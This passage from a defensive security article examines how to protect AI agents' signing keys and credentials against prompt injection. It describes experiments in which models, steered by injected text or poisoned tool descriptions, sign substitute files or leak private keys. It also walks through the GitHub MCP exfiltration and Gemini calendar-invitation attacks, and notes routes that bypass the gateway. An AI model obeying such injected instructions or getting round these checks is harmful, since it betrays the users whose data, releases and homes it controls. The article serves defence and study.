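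Sambrook and Sovio argue that the method would work for other actions if the operator can state the exact effect beforehand. For example, an operator could register the amount and recipient of a payment before the agent opens the invoice. The gateway would then compare the payment with the record and ignore the agent's reasons.

An approved file can match its commitment and still be unsafe. If a poisoned package altered the program during the build, the developer would hash the altered file and the gateway would accept it. The developer therefore needs to take the hash from a build that neither the agent nor any uninspected package could influence.

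### Tests with injected instructions

To test the system, Sambrook and Sovio used an attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The text is written to look like an important message from the user, with an instruction to do something else before the real task. They combined three signing tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 144 trials with the protections off and 144 with them on. In the protected trials, the runner registered the correct hash before the agent started.

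| Attacker's goal | Trials in each condition | Successes at baseline | Successes with protection | What prevents success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute file | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | Hash does not match |
| Sign another file before the real task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | Hash does not match |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | No key file exists |
| All goals | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

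No attack succeeded in the 144 protected trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 2.6%. The case for the hash check is stronger than that figure suggests, because its result depends on a comparison that anyone can inspect in the code. The trials mainly confirm that the code works as designed. These results don't apply to an attacker who bypasses the gateway.

The combined baseline of 18.1% mixes two different setups. In the 108 trials testing whether an agent could obtain a wrong signature, the agent used the same PKCS#11 key store as in the protected runs, but the gateway's checks were switched off. The attacks succeeded 18 times (16.7%), which shows how much key storage achieves by itself. In the 36 key-theft trials, the agent had an ordinary file server with a private key in a readable file, so these trials compare a key in a file with a key in a device.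 Their protected result was certain in advance because the protected setup had no key file to read.

The models failed in different ways. Qwen signed a substitute file in 11 of 24 trials and never revealed the key. DeepSeek signed a substitute once in 24 trials but revealed the key in six of 12. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, followed the injected text only once in 48 trials. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the main result because it would have shown little about the gateway. Including it would lower the baseline to about 14%.

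Good training may not be enough protection, despite that model's record. Sambrook and Sovio point out that resistance varies between model versions and that further training can remove it. In their tests, gpt-oss-120b had a success rate of 21.7% through one hosting service and 14.6% through another, under the same model name.

In every trial, the model was told to follow all instructions without refusing, which favours the attacker, but the fixed attack text was probably weaker than one written for a particular target. The baseline rates are therefore not estimates for everyday use.

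Sambrook and Sovio also checked whether the system blocks legitimate work. The models completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, and gpt-oss-120b declined four others whether the protections were on or off. Only ten of the completed tasks ran with the protections on. By the same statistical method, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true blocking rate of up to about 28%, so the test rules out constant blocking but not occasional false alarms.

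### Poisoned tool descriptions

Injected text can also reach an agent through the descriptions of its tools. An agent often uses several MCP servers at once, and a malicious one can put instructions in a tool's description that reach the agent even if it never calls the tool. Approving a server once does not remove the risk. Sambrook and Sovio cite a 2025 flaw in the code editor Cursor that left an MCP configuration approved after someone had edited it.

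They first measured how often their three models followed poisoned tool descriptions from MCPTox, a public collection of attacks on general-purpose tools. The attacks succeeded in 36.7% to 48.3% of the 60 trials per model. After being rewritten for signing tools, the same attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 9.4% of trials. None succeeded in the 32 trials per model in which the operator had registered a hash.

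Because the rewritten attacks were so weak, Sambrook and Sovio wrote three of their own, which directed a signature to a file the attacker chose. At baseline, these attacks worked on gpt-oss-120b in nine of nine trials, on DeepSeek in eight of nine, and on Qwen in none. They never worked with a registered hash. The hash check treats poisoned descriptions and poisoned documents the same way because it examines only the file the agent submits.

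When no hash was registered, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 baseline trials on gpt-oss-120b and in all 30 on DeepSeek. Sambrook and Sovio then turned on a rule requiring a person to approve any signature without a commitment, and no attack succeeded. But no person took part, and the gateway treated the lack of an answer as a refusal. In a harmless task that also required approval, the test program approved the request automatically. The experiments therefore show that the gateway stops and requests approval, but they didn't test whether a person would make the right decision.

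For comparison, Sambrook and Sovio cite published results for MCIP, a defence designed to recognise attacks in the agent's conversation. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%. Those tests used different attacks and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Sambrook and Sovio's own.

### Speed

Without the judge, a signature through the gateway took about 10 milliseconds with a software key store and about 350 milliseconds on a physical TPM, where the chip's signing took nearly all of that time. The judge added roughly a second in either case.

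The TPM performed poorly when many agents used it at once. With 20 agents, the average request took 31 seconds, and 67 of 100 requests failed because signing was so slow that the agents' five-minute sessions expired before it finished. The software store handled the same number of agents with an average of 168 milliseconds and no signing errors. The TPM's delay would be noticeable to a company with dozens of agents sharing one TPM, but not to a developer who signs one release a week.

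### Where the protection stops

The hash check requires the operator to know the exact content before the agent starts. That is possible when a developer has a finished release file, but not when they ask an agent to find a bug, fix it and sign the result, because the fix doesn't exist yet. The gateway then has to prompt a person every time, as would a much simpler design that used a hardware key and a prompt before each signature. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge this and say their system's benefit is that signing needs no prompt when the content is committed in advance. They have not limited how many approval requests can reach the operator, who may start to approve them without looking.

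The gateway's tracking of outside content has a gap too. It marks a session when the agent fetches a web page, but it does not mark files. An agent could save text from a web page to disk and read it back in a later session as if it were the operator's own. This can't happen in Sambrook and Sovio's prototype because its agent has no tool for writing files, but a coding agent can hardly work without one. The gap matters most if the operator has switched off the rule that requires approval for signatures without a commitment, because when that rule is on, it applies wherever the text came from.

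*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a separate test of two checks outside the model. One admits only content with a valid authentication tag, a short code that a trusted program computes with a secret key. The other allows a deletion only with a token issued beforehand. With both active, no attack succeeded in 150 trials for each combination of four models and three channels, and at least 99.3% of legitimate actions went through. This result covers only content with a missing or forged tag. If a trusted program tags a document that an attacker wrote, the first check admits it. The attack can then succeed if that program can also issue tokens, or if the second check doesn't cover the action. A valid tag proves which program handled a document, not that the content is safe, just as a registered hash proves only which file the developer chose.

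A second route to the same key would let an agent bypass the gateway. Sambrook and Sovio show how one line of configuration lets the ordinary SSH and Git programs sign directly with the hardware device, without any of the gateway's checks. If the developer keeps this setup on the laptop for urgent releases and it uses the same key, an agent that can run commands can use it too. Sambrook and Sovio advise giving the agent a separate key, or a separate section of the device with its own PIN, and keeping the direct configuration off any computer the agent can reach.

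The evidence from real hardware is limited. The main trials used SoftHSMv2, the software key store, which has no resistance to tampering. The general tests also passed on the TPM, but Sambrook and Sovio did not repeat the injection trials there. They argue that only the speed would change, because the checks run before a request reaches the device. This is reasonable for the hash comparison, but running the checks first also means that the device takes no part in that comparison.

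The gateway is a Python program on an ordinary computer. Anyone with administrator control of that computer can alter the program, or take the device's PIN from it and request signatures directly. Sambrook and Sovio exclude the case of a compromised kernel, although agents at OpenAI have already gained administrator access. Against an agent with that access to the gateway's computer, the hash check works only if the device performs it, using a hash that the computer could not have changed.

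## A separate secret for each service and agent

Besides signing the release file, the agent has to upload it, and perhaps announce the release on a website and pay a hosting bill. Each of these services requires a credential. If one secret unlocks every service, a leak at any point exposes all of them.

Global secrets come in three common kinds:

- A hardware wallet's master seed. Whoever copies it has every key, including those the wallet has not generated yet.
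- An account-wide token, which a service accepts as permission for anything in the account.
- A key that a manufacturer puts in every device of a production batch. Whoever extracts it from one device can make statements that appear to come from any of the others.

An operator can keep the seed inside a device, but a token has to be sent to the service with each request, and a batch key is in thousands of devices that other people own.

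### One token for every repository

The GitHub case in Ganesan's table of incidents was a demonstration by security researchers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how they set up an account with a public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then took four steps:

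1. The attacker posted an issue in the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can, with instructions for the agent in its text.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the malicious issue and followed it into the private repositories.
4. The agent put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository.

The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. A single demonstration with one model, Claude 4 Opus, can't show how often the attack would succeed. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

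According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the MCP server could reach private data because it acted through the user's account. The token permitted every call the agent made, so the attack exploited no bug in the server and GitHub had nothing to patch.

If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read any private ones. Invariant Labs considers fixed permissions too rigid for many agents and recommends a rule in its own product, Guardrails, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This suits an agent that works on different projects on different days. But the token still covers the whole account, and an agent that can run commands might find it and bypass the rule by calling GitHub directly. A narrow token would still block access to other private repositories in that case, because GitHub itself enforces the token's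 limits.

Long-lived tokens are common in agent tools. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix, which found that 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions and an expiry time. The figures don't show how much access each token gave.

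### Why the browser names the site

Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, avoid a shared secret by using a different key pair for each relying party. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the standard. As W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) explains, the user's authenticator, such as a security key or phone, generates a key pair when the user registers with a site. It stores the private key with the site's domain name and gives the site the public key. A later login works as follows:

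1. The site sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the request to the authenticator, along with the address of the site that made it.
3. The authenticator finds a key registered for that domain and signs a message that covers both the challenge and the address.
4. The site checks the signature and confirms that the address is its own.

A thief who steals the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in anywhere.

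The browser supplies the address because people misread addresses. A user who follows a link to examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, may take it for example.com and type in a password. The browser takes the domain from the connection it opened, and the authenticator has no key for examp1e.com, so the login fails even if the user is fooled.

A language model can be fooled in the same way. Suppose an operator installs a tool called login(site), and the model fills in the site's name. A fake site requests a challenge from the real example.com, passes it to the agent, and tells the agent to log in to "example.com". The tool produces a signature that the real site will accept, and the agent returns it to the fake site, which lets the attacker log in to the real one.

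W3C warns that a third party carrying messages between a browser and an authenticator can, if careless, give a malicious site a login that is valid elsewhere. To prevent this, Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator takes the site's address from the live connection, and the model can't change it.

Ordinary passkeys don't suit an unattended agent because they normally require a person to act at each login. But an agent's keys can still be limited to one service each, as passkeys are. Ganesan would give each agent its own key for each service, so five agents that each use ten services would need 50 keys. The operator could then cancel one agent's access to one service without affecting the rest.

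However, a domain is a coarse boundary. W3C notes that malicious code on any address within a passkey's scope can undo its protection. The August 2026 version of the standard also allows that scope to extend beyond one domain, as PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* describes. A passkey would not have prevented the GitHub attack, because the public and private repositories were in the same account on the same site.

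### Deriving many keys from one secret

A small device may not have room for 50 keys, let alone thousands. One solution in the W3C standard is for the authenticator to encrypt each private key under a key built into the hardware and let the website store the ciphertext. Another is to compute each key when the device needs it:

*service key* = KDF(*master*, *service name*)

A key derivation function (KDF) always gives the same key for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from that key to the master secret. Adding the agent's name as another input gives each agent a different key at each service.

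If the key for the upload service leaks, the attacker can use that service but can't compute the master or the key for any other service. To replace the leaked key, the operator adds a version number to the inputs and registers the new key with the service. The master is still a global secret, but it only has to leave the device for a backup.

This protection requires a long, random master. If the master is a guessable password, an attacker can run millions of guesses through the KDF and compare each result with a leaked key. The device also has to control which service names a caller may use. If it returns a key for any name, a hijacked agent can request the bank's key as easily as the upload service's.

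### When a child key reveals its parent

Bitcoin wallets use a form of key derivation that can fail badly. In *Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets*, the standard known as BIP32, Wuille (2012) set out to let an online shop create a fresh Bitcoin address for each order without giving its web server the private keys that spend the money. The server computes new public keys from a parent public key.

Let *k* be the parent's private key and *K* = *kG* its public key. Here *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and multiplying it by *k* is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Each parent also has a chain code *c*, 256 additional bits that go into every derivation. For child number *i*, the wallet computes

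*t* = left half of HMAC-SHA512(*c*, *K* ‖ *i*)

*child* = *k* + *t* mod *n*

HMAC-SHA512 is a hash function that takes a key, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and mod *n* gives the remainder after division by *n*, a fixed number close to 2²⁵⁶. The right half of the hash becomes the child's own chain code. The server has *K* and *c*, so it can compute the same *t* and obtain the child's public key, *K* + *tG*, without needing *k*.

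The hash is one-way, but the wallet adds its output to the parent key, and anyone can reverse an addition. Take *n* = 101, a parent key of 37 and *t* = 58:

*child* = 37 + 58 mod 101 = 95

An attacker who learns the child key, 95, and can compute *t* from the parent's public key and chain code recovers the parent:

*parent* = 95 − 58 mod 101 = 37

The keys of all the other children can then be calculated. If *t* is 80 for the next child, its key is the remainder when 37 + 80 = 117 is divided by 101, which is 16. Real keys have about 77 digits, but subtracting them is just as simple.

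Wuille acknowledges that anyone who has the parent's public key and chain code, together called an extended public key, can compute the parent's private key once any ordinary private key below it leaks. The leaked key can even be a grandchild's, because the attacker can repeat the subtraction at each level.

An operator could easily create this situation. Suppose a purchasing agent has one child key for small payments, and a bookkeeping program has the extended public key to watch the balance. Wuille recommends sharing extended public keys with auditors for this purpose. Neither program can spend from the rest of the wallet. But if the agent can also read the bookkeeping program's files, it has both keys and can compute the parent key. The operator may have left the extended public key in an ordinary file because it is called public.

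Hardened derivation, which Wuille added in April 2013, puts the parent's private key into the hash in place of the public one:

*t* = left half of HMAC-SHA512(*c*, 0 ‖ *k* ‖ *i*)

The attacker still has the child key, 95, but now needs *k* to compute *t*, and *k* is the parent key the attacker is trying to find. The child key alone is consistent with every possible parent key, such as 1 with *t* = 94 or 2 with *t* = 93. Trying every parent key is easy when *n* is 101 but infeasible when *n* is close to 2²⁵⁶.

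The web server doesn't have *k* either, so it can't compute public keys for hardened children. BIP32 therefore offers both kinds of derivation. Its default layout uses hardened derivation for accounts and ordinary derivation for the addresses within each account. A leaked address key can expose its own account, but not the master key or other accounts. An operator who gives keys to several agents should give each agent its own hardened account.

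### Returning a secret or only a result

A device that derives keys soundly can still reveal the derived key. The passkey standard includes an optional feature called the PRF extension. PRF stands for pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A website supplies an input, the browser hashes it with a fixed label, and the authenticator returns 32 bytes that depend on both the input and the passkey. The page receives those bytes and can use them as a key to encrypt the user's files.

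The 32 bytes are then in the browser's memory, where an agent that can run code in the page can copy them and keep decrypting the files after the user unplugs the authenticator. The damage is limited because other passkeys and inputs give unrelated outputs. A site can also change the key by choosing a new random input and encrypting the files again. W3C warns that a page could also leak the key by accident. The browser's standard method for converting a login response to text includes the PRF output, so a page that sends the whole response to its server may send the encryption key with it.

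Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, plans something similar for agents. Its *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026) promised "hardware-derived secret management via the Ledger Keyring Protocol" for the second quarter of that year. Ledger's developer guide describes the device as a "hardware gate" for encrypting the credentials agents use. The wording suggests that software outside the device receives a derived secret, but neither document explains what the protocol returns, which an operator needs to know before trusting it with an agent's credentials.

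A device can instead keep the derived key and return only a result, such as a signature or one decrypted message. A hijacked agent can then decrypt only what it submits while it has access to the device. This is slower, because all the data has to pass through a small chip. A common compromise is to encrypt each file under its own key and have the device release only the key for the requested file. The release-signing device doesn't need this compromise, because it receives only the file's hash.

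### Tokens bound to a key

Most online services don't ask for a hardware signature on every request. They issue a token at login and accept it until it expires. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to make such a token useless to a thief:

1. The agent's client software generates a key pair, ideally in hardware, and uses it to sign its request for a token.
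2. The service ties the token to the public key.
3. For each later request, the client signs a new proof. It contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the proof with the public key tied to the token.

DPoP would have made the tokens that the Nx malware published on GitHub useless to the people who found them, provided the private keys had stayed in hardware. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because the agent's own client would have signed a valid proof for each call and the token would still have covered every repository.

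Fett and colleagues describe several other gaps. Malicious code inside the client can't copy a key held in hardware, but it can request proofs while the client is online and use them from another computer. It can also prepare proofs with future dates. In their example, a bank employee creates proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this later use by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the service, but that check is optional. Without it, the prepared proofs work until the token expires, so the token should be short-lived.

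If the service allows a new login without the user's involvement, the same malicious code might start one in the background and tie the resulting token to the attacker's own key, in which case the hardware key offers no protection.

A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the contents of a request. A proof for uploading a file to a certain address is valid whether the file is the approved release or a tampered one. The encrypted connection normally prevents outsiders from changing the file in transit, but a hijacked agent can choose the wrong file before the upload begins.

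### Brokers for services that accept only bearer tokens

DPoP works only if the service supports it. For other services, an operator can put a broker, a separate program that holds the bearer token, between the agent and the service. The agent sends requests without the token, and the broker adds it before forwarding them. Ganesan's design includes a broker for older services and never exposes the token to the model. It still places actions taken through the broker in one of its lower assurance levels, below those that use keys in dedicated hardware.

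An attacker can still copy the token from the broker's memory, so the broker should run under a different user account from the agent, or on another computer. The broker must also choose the destination of each request itself. If the agent can supply the address, injected text can make the agent name the attacker's server, and the broker will send the token there. A service's reply can also leak the token, for instance in an error message that repeats the original request, so the broker should check replies before returning them.

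Hiding a token from the model doesn't reduce the access the token grants. GitHub's MCP server was in effect a broker, since it made the calls to GitHub for the agent, and Invariant Labs' attack succeeded without the model needing to see the token. A broker protects private repositories only if its token excludes them or the broker blocks requests that name them.

### Attestation keys shared by a batch

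A separate login key for each website prevents sites from discovering that they have the same user, but attestation can undo this. A device signs its attestations with a dedicated key. If that key is unique to the device, every site that asks for an attestation sees the same certificate, and the sites can compare certificates to link the user's accounts. W3C warns of this, and Ganesan lists it as a limitation of the Agent Authenticator.

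A manufacturer can protect privacy by putting the same attestation key in every device in a batch. If 100,000 devices share the key, a site learns only that the user owns one of them. But an attacker who extracts the key from a single device can certify keys held in ordinary software as if they were in genuine hardware, and no site can tell which device the attestation key came from.

The login keys in the other devices remain secret, and people can still log in with them. But their attestations are no longer useful, because W3C requires the issuer to revoke the certificate of a compromised attestation key. The manufacturer may be able to install new attestation keys through a firmware update. If it can't, as with a YubiKey, sites may be unable to trust new attestations from any device in the batch.

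Ganesan suggests telling sites only how strongly a device protects its keys, which reduces tracking but does not end it. Ganesan leaves for future work cryptographic schemes that let a device prove it is genuine without revealing which device it is.

A company that signs its own releases has little reason to hide which device it uses, so it is better off with a unique attestation key. The issuer can then revoke one compromised device without affecting others. A batch key makes more sense for someone whose agents use one device for several accounts that should not be linked.

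## Narrow commands instead of general access

Separate keys limit which accounts a hijacked agent can reach, but not what it can do in them. For example, it can still use the release key to sign a tampered file. An operator can reduce that risk by giving the agent commands that each request one defined action, instead of general use of a key, an app or a household device.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

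Most programs on a laptop run with ambient authority, the permission they have because of where they run. When a build script opens a file, it supplies only the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the user's account may open it. The name and the permission come from different sources, as they did when Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's preferred alternative, the capability, combines the two in one reference. The idea goes back to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* described giving each running program a list of capabilities. Each entry named an object and specified what the program could do with it. Programs in such a system can pass capabilities to one another but can't alter them or make up new ones.

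Most operating systems use access control lists instead, which record beside each file who may use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reject the common belief that the two methods are equivalent. Both can be drawn as the same table, with users down the side and files across the top, where an access control list is one column and a user's list of capabilities is one row. But the table leaves out how a program names the file it wants. With access control lists, a program needs a separate name such as a file path, and anyone can write a path, including a stranger who edits a README. With capabilities, a program can't name anything it has no permission to use.

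Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how finely they distinguish callers. Somebody has to keep an access control list up to date, so it usually names user accounts, which rarely change. In a capability system, every running program can have its own permissions. If an agent's build script starts an installer, both programs get the developer's permissions under an access control list. In a capability system, the installer starts with only the permissions that the build script passes to it.

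Miller and colleagues explain how to take back a capability, which critics had claimed was impossible. They use a forwarder, a small component that passes messages on. In the release example, the operator's trusted software would give the agent a reference to a forwarder in front of the signing device, and keep the switch that turns the forwarder off. After the release, the software would turn it off. The agent would still have its reference, but requests sent through it would no longer reach the device. If the agent had passed the reference to a build script, the script would lose access at the same moment.

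A PKCS#11 handle names a key, but the permission to use that key comes from the login, so the handle is not a capability. Replacing it with a capability would confine the agent to one key. The agent could still use that key on any file, so the protection also depends on which command the capability permits.

### Three ways to request a signature

Most signing devices accept a command that amounts to "sign these 32 bytes", where the bytes are supposed to be the hash of the release file. The device can check their length, whether the caller may use the key, and how many signatures it has already made. But every hash looks random, so the device can't tell whether this one came from the finished release, last week's build, or a login challenge whose signature another service would accept. Manufacturers like this command because it is fast and works with files of any size.

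The command "sign this file" sends the whole file to the device, which computes the hash itself and can inspect the contents before signing. It can refuse anything that isn't a software package, or a package whose header names a different project. Sending the whole file takes longer, with a 200-megabyte file needing more than three minutes at one megabyte a second. The header check also won't catch a tampered file if the attacker gives it a correct header.

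For "sign release 2.1 of this project", the device keeps a record of the project and the last version it signed. It composes the message itself:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*("release" ‖ *project* ‖ *version* ‖ *H*(*m*)))

The device checks that it recognizes the project, that 2.1 is later than the last version, and that it has not signed a 2.1 before. The customers' update programs rebuild the same message to check the signature, so a signature for one project fails on another. The message format must mark where each part ends. Otherwise, project "app2" version "1.0" and project "app" version "21.0" would both produce "app21.0", and one signature would work for both.

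| Command | What the device can check | What a hijacked agent can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Sign these 32 bytes | Length, caller, number of signatures | A signature on any message of any kind |
| Sign this file | Also the file's format and header | Signatures on any number of tampered files with a correct header |
| Sign release 2.1 of this project | Also the project, the version and whether 2.1 is already signed | One signature on a tampered file labelled 2.1 |

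Even the narrowest of these commands can put a valid signature on malware, because the project name and version number don't show which file the developer meant. The device needs another way to check the file. It could compare the file's hash with one that the developer registered beforehand, as in Sambrook and Sovio's gateway, or require a signature from a build server that the agent can't control.

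The narrow command also gives no protection if the device still accepts the broad one for the same key. An attacker could write the message for release 2.2 on any computer, hash it, and submit the hash under "sign these 32 bytes". The device would sign it without checking the version or anything else, and customers' computers would accept the signature. The TPM's designers had to solve this problem for statements that the chip itself generates.

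### The TPM's restricted signing key

A TPM signs attestations about itself and its computer, for example that it holds a certain key or that the machine started with certain software. If the key that signs attestations also signed any hash a program submitted, malicious software could write a false attestation that the machine had started cleanly, hash it, and get a genuine signature on it.

The TPM specification prevents this with restricted signing keys. Botan, an open-source cryptography library, quotes the rule in its documentation: such a key "may only sign a digest that was produced by the TPM", a digest being a hash. A program that wants a restricted key to sign outside data has to follow these steps:

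1. The program sends the data itself to the TPM, which computes the hash.
2. The TPM looks at how the data begins. Its own statements all start with a four-byte marker called TPM_GENERATED_VALUE.
3. If the data doesn't start with the marker, the TPM returns the hash with a ticket, a code that only this TPM can produce. If the data does start with it, the program gets no valid ticket.
4. The program submits the hash and the ticket to the signing command.
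5. The TPM checks that the ticket is genuine and belongs to that hash, and then signs.

By the fourth step the TPM receives only a hash, as in "sign these 32 bytes". According to Debian's *tpm2_sign* manual page, the ticket shows that the TPM did the hashing and that the data did not begin with the marker. A relying party that knows the key is restricted can therefore trust that any signed statement with the marker came from the TPM. The TCG specification, *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), also requires a restricted key to have a fixed signing scheme, so a caller can't choose a different one for each request. Ordinary TPM keys don't require a ticket, and a comment in Botan's *tpm2_pkops.cpp* notes that software may do the hashing for them.

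The TPM checks only whether the data's opening bytes match the marker it puts on its own attestations. A tampered release file doesn't start with that marker, so a restricted key will sign it. Moving a release key into a TPM and restricting it therefore protects the TPM's attestations but doesn't prevent tampered releases from being signed.

A signing device could use the same method for its own commands, though. It would start each release message it composes with the word "release", refuse any outside data that begins with that word, and hash all other outside data itself. The key could then sign other documents without the risk that one of them passes for a release.

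### KeyOS and its small kernel

Foundation, which makes Passport hardware wallets, wants to organise a whole operating system around narrow requests. *The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026) argues that today's systems can identify the program that makes a request but can't determine whether the user or an agent in the user's session caused it. It proposes Foundation's own system, KeyOS, as a remedy.

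KeyOS has a microkernel. A flaw in an operating system's kernel can expose everything on the machine, so a microkernel does only a few jobs, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Storage, networking and device drivers run as separate services with fewer privileges. These services can't read each other's memory and have to send explicit requests.

For the release, the agent would send a message proposing a signature. A policy service would check the message against the operator's rules, and another service would show it to the operator if the rules require approval. The signing service would use the key only after these steps. Foundation wants each message to specify a consequence, such as deploying a particular commit to a particular environment, instead of requesting general access to an account. Small requests could go through automatically.

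All of this is the manufacturer's account of its own product. Foundation says the kernel has roughly 9,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for Linux, and that a serious team could review it. That is plausible, since a reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need about 90 hours. But the essay cites no outside review and reports no tests with agents.

The line count also leaves out most of the code that decides whether to sign. The policy service, the approval screen and the signing service run outside the kernel, and a mistake in any of them could release a bad signature even if the kernel works perfectly. Foundation concedes that "a secure system can faithfully execute the wrong request" and gives the example of a hardware security module that signs the wrong data. If the signing service accepts "sign these 32 bytes", strict isolation only ensures that this uninformative request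 arrives intact. The useful part of the proposal is therefore the content of the messages, which developers could also adopt on an ordinary operating system. A small kernel makes it harder for an agent to bypass the services that check those messages.

### Phone functions for assistants

Phone makers face the same choice when they let an assistant use an app. On Android, developers can offer App Functions, named tasks that an assistant can call. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) gives "send a message", "create a note" and "schedule a meeting" as examples, and describes them as tasks that both the app's developer and the user have chosen to make available. Apple's counterpart is App Intents. A developer declares an action and the type of each value it needs, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can then run it.

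Android also has a much broader method, called Computer Control. The assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and imitates a person's taps and typing while the user does something else. This works with apps whose developers have offered no functions, but the phone can no longer check most of what it otherwise could.

An assistant could add milk to a shopping list by calling a function in the app or by controlling the screen. With the function, the assistant supplies one piece of text, and the app can limit its length and put it on the list. Injected text can at worst add a strange entry. With screen control, the assistant sends Android a series of taps, and the permission that lets it add milk would also let it place an order or change the delivery address. The assistant also has to read the screen, where a dishonest seller's product description could contain instructions for it.

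A named function can still be too general. If "send a message" accepts any recipient and any text, a hijacked assistant can use it to forward private mail to an attacker. A function that reads text messages may return the login codes that banks and other services send by SMS, which makes it nearly as dangerous as an account-wide token. The app's developer could replace the first function with "reply to this conversation" and make the second leave out messages that contain codes.

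### The European dispute over access

Google and the European Union are in dispute over these functions, many of which Google reserves for its own assistant, Gemini. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, to order Google to give rival assistants equally effective access to 11 Android features.

Google may require certification for five of the features, including App Functions, screen control and changes to system settings. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) says a certified assistant could use Google's own apps to read and draft email in Gmail, manage calendar events, take content from stored documents, read and send text messages, and place phone calls. The other six features, including a continuous feed from the microphone, camera, screen and location sensors, need no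 certification.

Users must consent to each kind of access. Today, apps other than Google's must ask at each use, but rivals will get the same lighter consent prompts as Google's own services. As a result, an operator who relies on prompts and indicators to notice what an assistant is doing may see fewer of them.

Google warns that giving outside apps such deep permissions bypasses hardware safeguards and risks a security catastrophe, according to Siddiqui's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds the final decision more flexible than the April draft because the certification scheme returns some discretion to Google. Google writes the scheme's terms, but independent bodies may also certify assistants. According to The Hacker News, Google can't revoke an assistant's certification, though it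 can remove the body that granted it.

The order has changed little on users' phones so far. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. The access is due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027, and the decision can still be challenged in court, as The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup* notes. HotHardware's *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals* reports that Apple, which faces a similar demand, has withheld its redesigned Siri from the EU rather than open it to rivals on the Commission's terms.

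Both sides argue mainly about which assistants may call these features. Certification can keep out a dishonest or careless developer, but an honest assistant can still follow instructions in an email. What an assistant is allowed to do therefore matters as much as which assistant it is, and the evidence comes from Google's own assistant.

### Calendar invitations that operated a home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini using their own accounts. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, which Gemini read when the victim asked about upcoming events. When the victim later thanked Gemini, it opened the windows of the flat. Other invitations made it switch on the boiler or the lights. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and calendar settings that allowed the invitation.

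Google had tried to keep Gemini's functions apart. Separate agents handled the calendar and the household devices, each with its own private working text, and only a central model could start either one. But the results that the calendar agent returned to the central model included the malicious title. The central model had authority over the windows and used it on a stranger's behalf, so it acted as a confused deputy even though the calendar agent had no access to the windows.

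The researchers demonstrated or analysed 14 outcomes and rated ten of them high risk or worse. They rated the open windows critical, because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the residents, and the boiler and lights high. These ratings are not measured success rates. To estimate likelihood, the researchers scored six factors, such as equipment and expertise, from 0 to 3 and took the average. The household attacks scored

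(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement for the paper, Google says that before publication it added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that detect injected instructions. It calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on real accounts. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that the classifiers filter out harmful content before Gemini answers. It gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may need confirmation, but does not list which household commands need it.

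Nassi and colleagues estimated how much a set of defences would help, including separation between agents and confirmation after the assistant has read outside data. They lowered the scores for the attacker's side to reflect the greater difficulty:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This average falls just under 1.2, the limit for "unlikely", and reduces the risk from open windows to medium. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33 and the risk would be high again under the same table. The estimate also assumes that the defences work as intended, but the researchers did not test Google's fixes.

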